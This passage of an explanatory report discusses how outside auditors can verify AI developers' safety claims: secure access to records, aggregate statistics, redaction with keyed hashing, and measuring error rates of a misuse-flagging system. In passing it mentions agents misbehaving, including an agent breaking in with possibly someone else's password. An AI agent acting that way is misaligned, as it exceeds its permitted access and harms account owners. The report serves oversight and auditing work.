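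Those rare patterns are often what a safety team needs. A minimum of 50 accounts protects a patient with an unusual disease, but it also hides a lone user planning an attack. Grouping works better for coordinated abuse, where hundreds of accounts send similar requests. But to stop the abuse, someone has to trace the cluster back to individual accounts, which removes the protection that grouping gave them.

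### What an outside auditor can check

Auditors need access to the training data to confirm that a model memorised an address, and they need transcripts of what agents did to check a claim that the agents rarely misbehave. Both the training data and the transcripts contain information about people who never agreed to an audit.

| Arrangement | What an outsider can verify | What the outsider must take on trust |
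|---|---|---|
| Secure access to original records | Whether a string was in the training data, or what an agent did | That the records are complete |
| Aggregate reporting | Whether the figures are consistent with each other and with outside tests | The records and labels behind the figures |
| Redacted records | The order of events and many of the judge's decisions | The hidden details, and that the redaction removed nothing relevant |

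Secure access allows the strongest checks. For example, SecureBio received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same weights but different safeguards, so it could distinguish the model's own refusals from blocking by external filters. It could not have made this distinction through public access to the finished product.

For a memorisation audit, the developer could provide a search tool for the training data instead of a copy. The auditor would submit a string and learn how often it occurred. Because the tool would show with certainty whether a string was in the data, anyone who misused it could learn more than from any attack on the model. The developer would therefore need to restrict access, limit the number of searches and record each one. The auditor would need to include strings with known counts to check that the search covered all the data.

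Aggregate figures expose the fewest people, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether the judge made errors or the developer left something out. Checking a random sample of the original records helps with claims about common events. Suppose a developer reports no serious misbehaviour in a million transcripts, and an auditor reads 300 at random and finds none. The 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1%, so there could still be about 10,000 cases. To check for rarer events, the auditor needs to search the full set. METR's reviewers could not do this when they assessed Anthropic's claim about misalignment from the company's internal report.

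Redaction often removes evidence that an auditor needs. The released version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter marks eight kinds of information, including names, addresses, phone numbers and secrets such as passwords. If it masks the email addresses in a training document and a model's output, the auditor can't tell whether they match. Masking a password in a transcript of a break-in also hides whether the agent used its own password or someone else's.

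The developer can partly solve this by replacing each detail with a code computed from the detail and a secret key. The same address then produces the same code everywhere, so the auditor can confirm a match without seeing the address. If the code didn't depend on a secret key, someone could compute the codes of all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers and find the one that matches a stored code. This method still misses near-matches, because changing one character changes the whole code.

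Private Safety Processing is harder to evaluate because OpenAI's staff cannot read the conversations it flags. To measure how often it raises false alarms or misses misuse, they need conversations that people have labelled. They can test it on invented conversations, but for real ones they depend on what customers choose to share. Customers appealing against a false alarm have a reason to share their conversations, while those who misuse the model do not, so shared cases would probably make false alarms look more common than they are.
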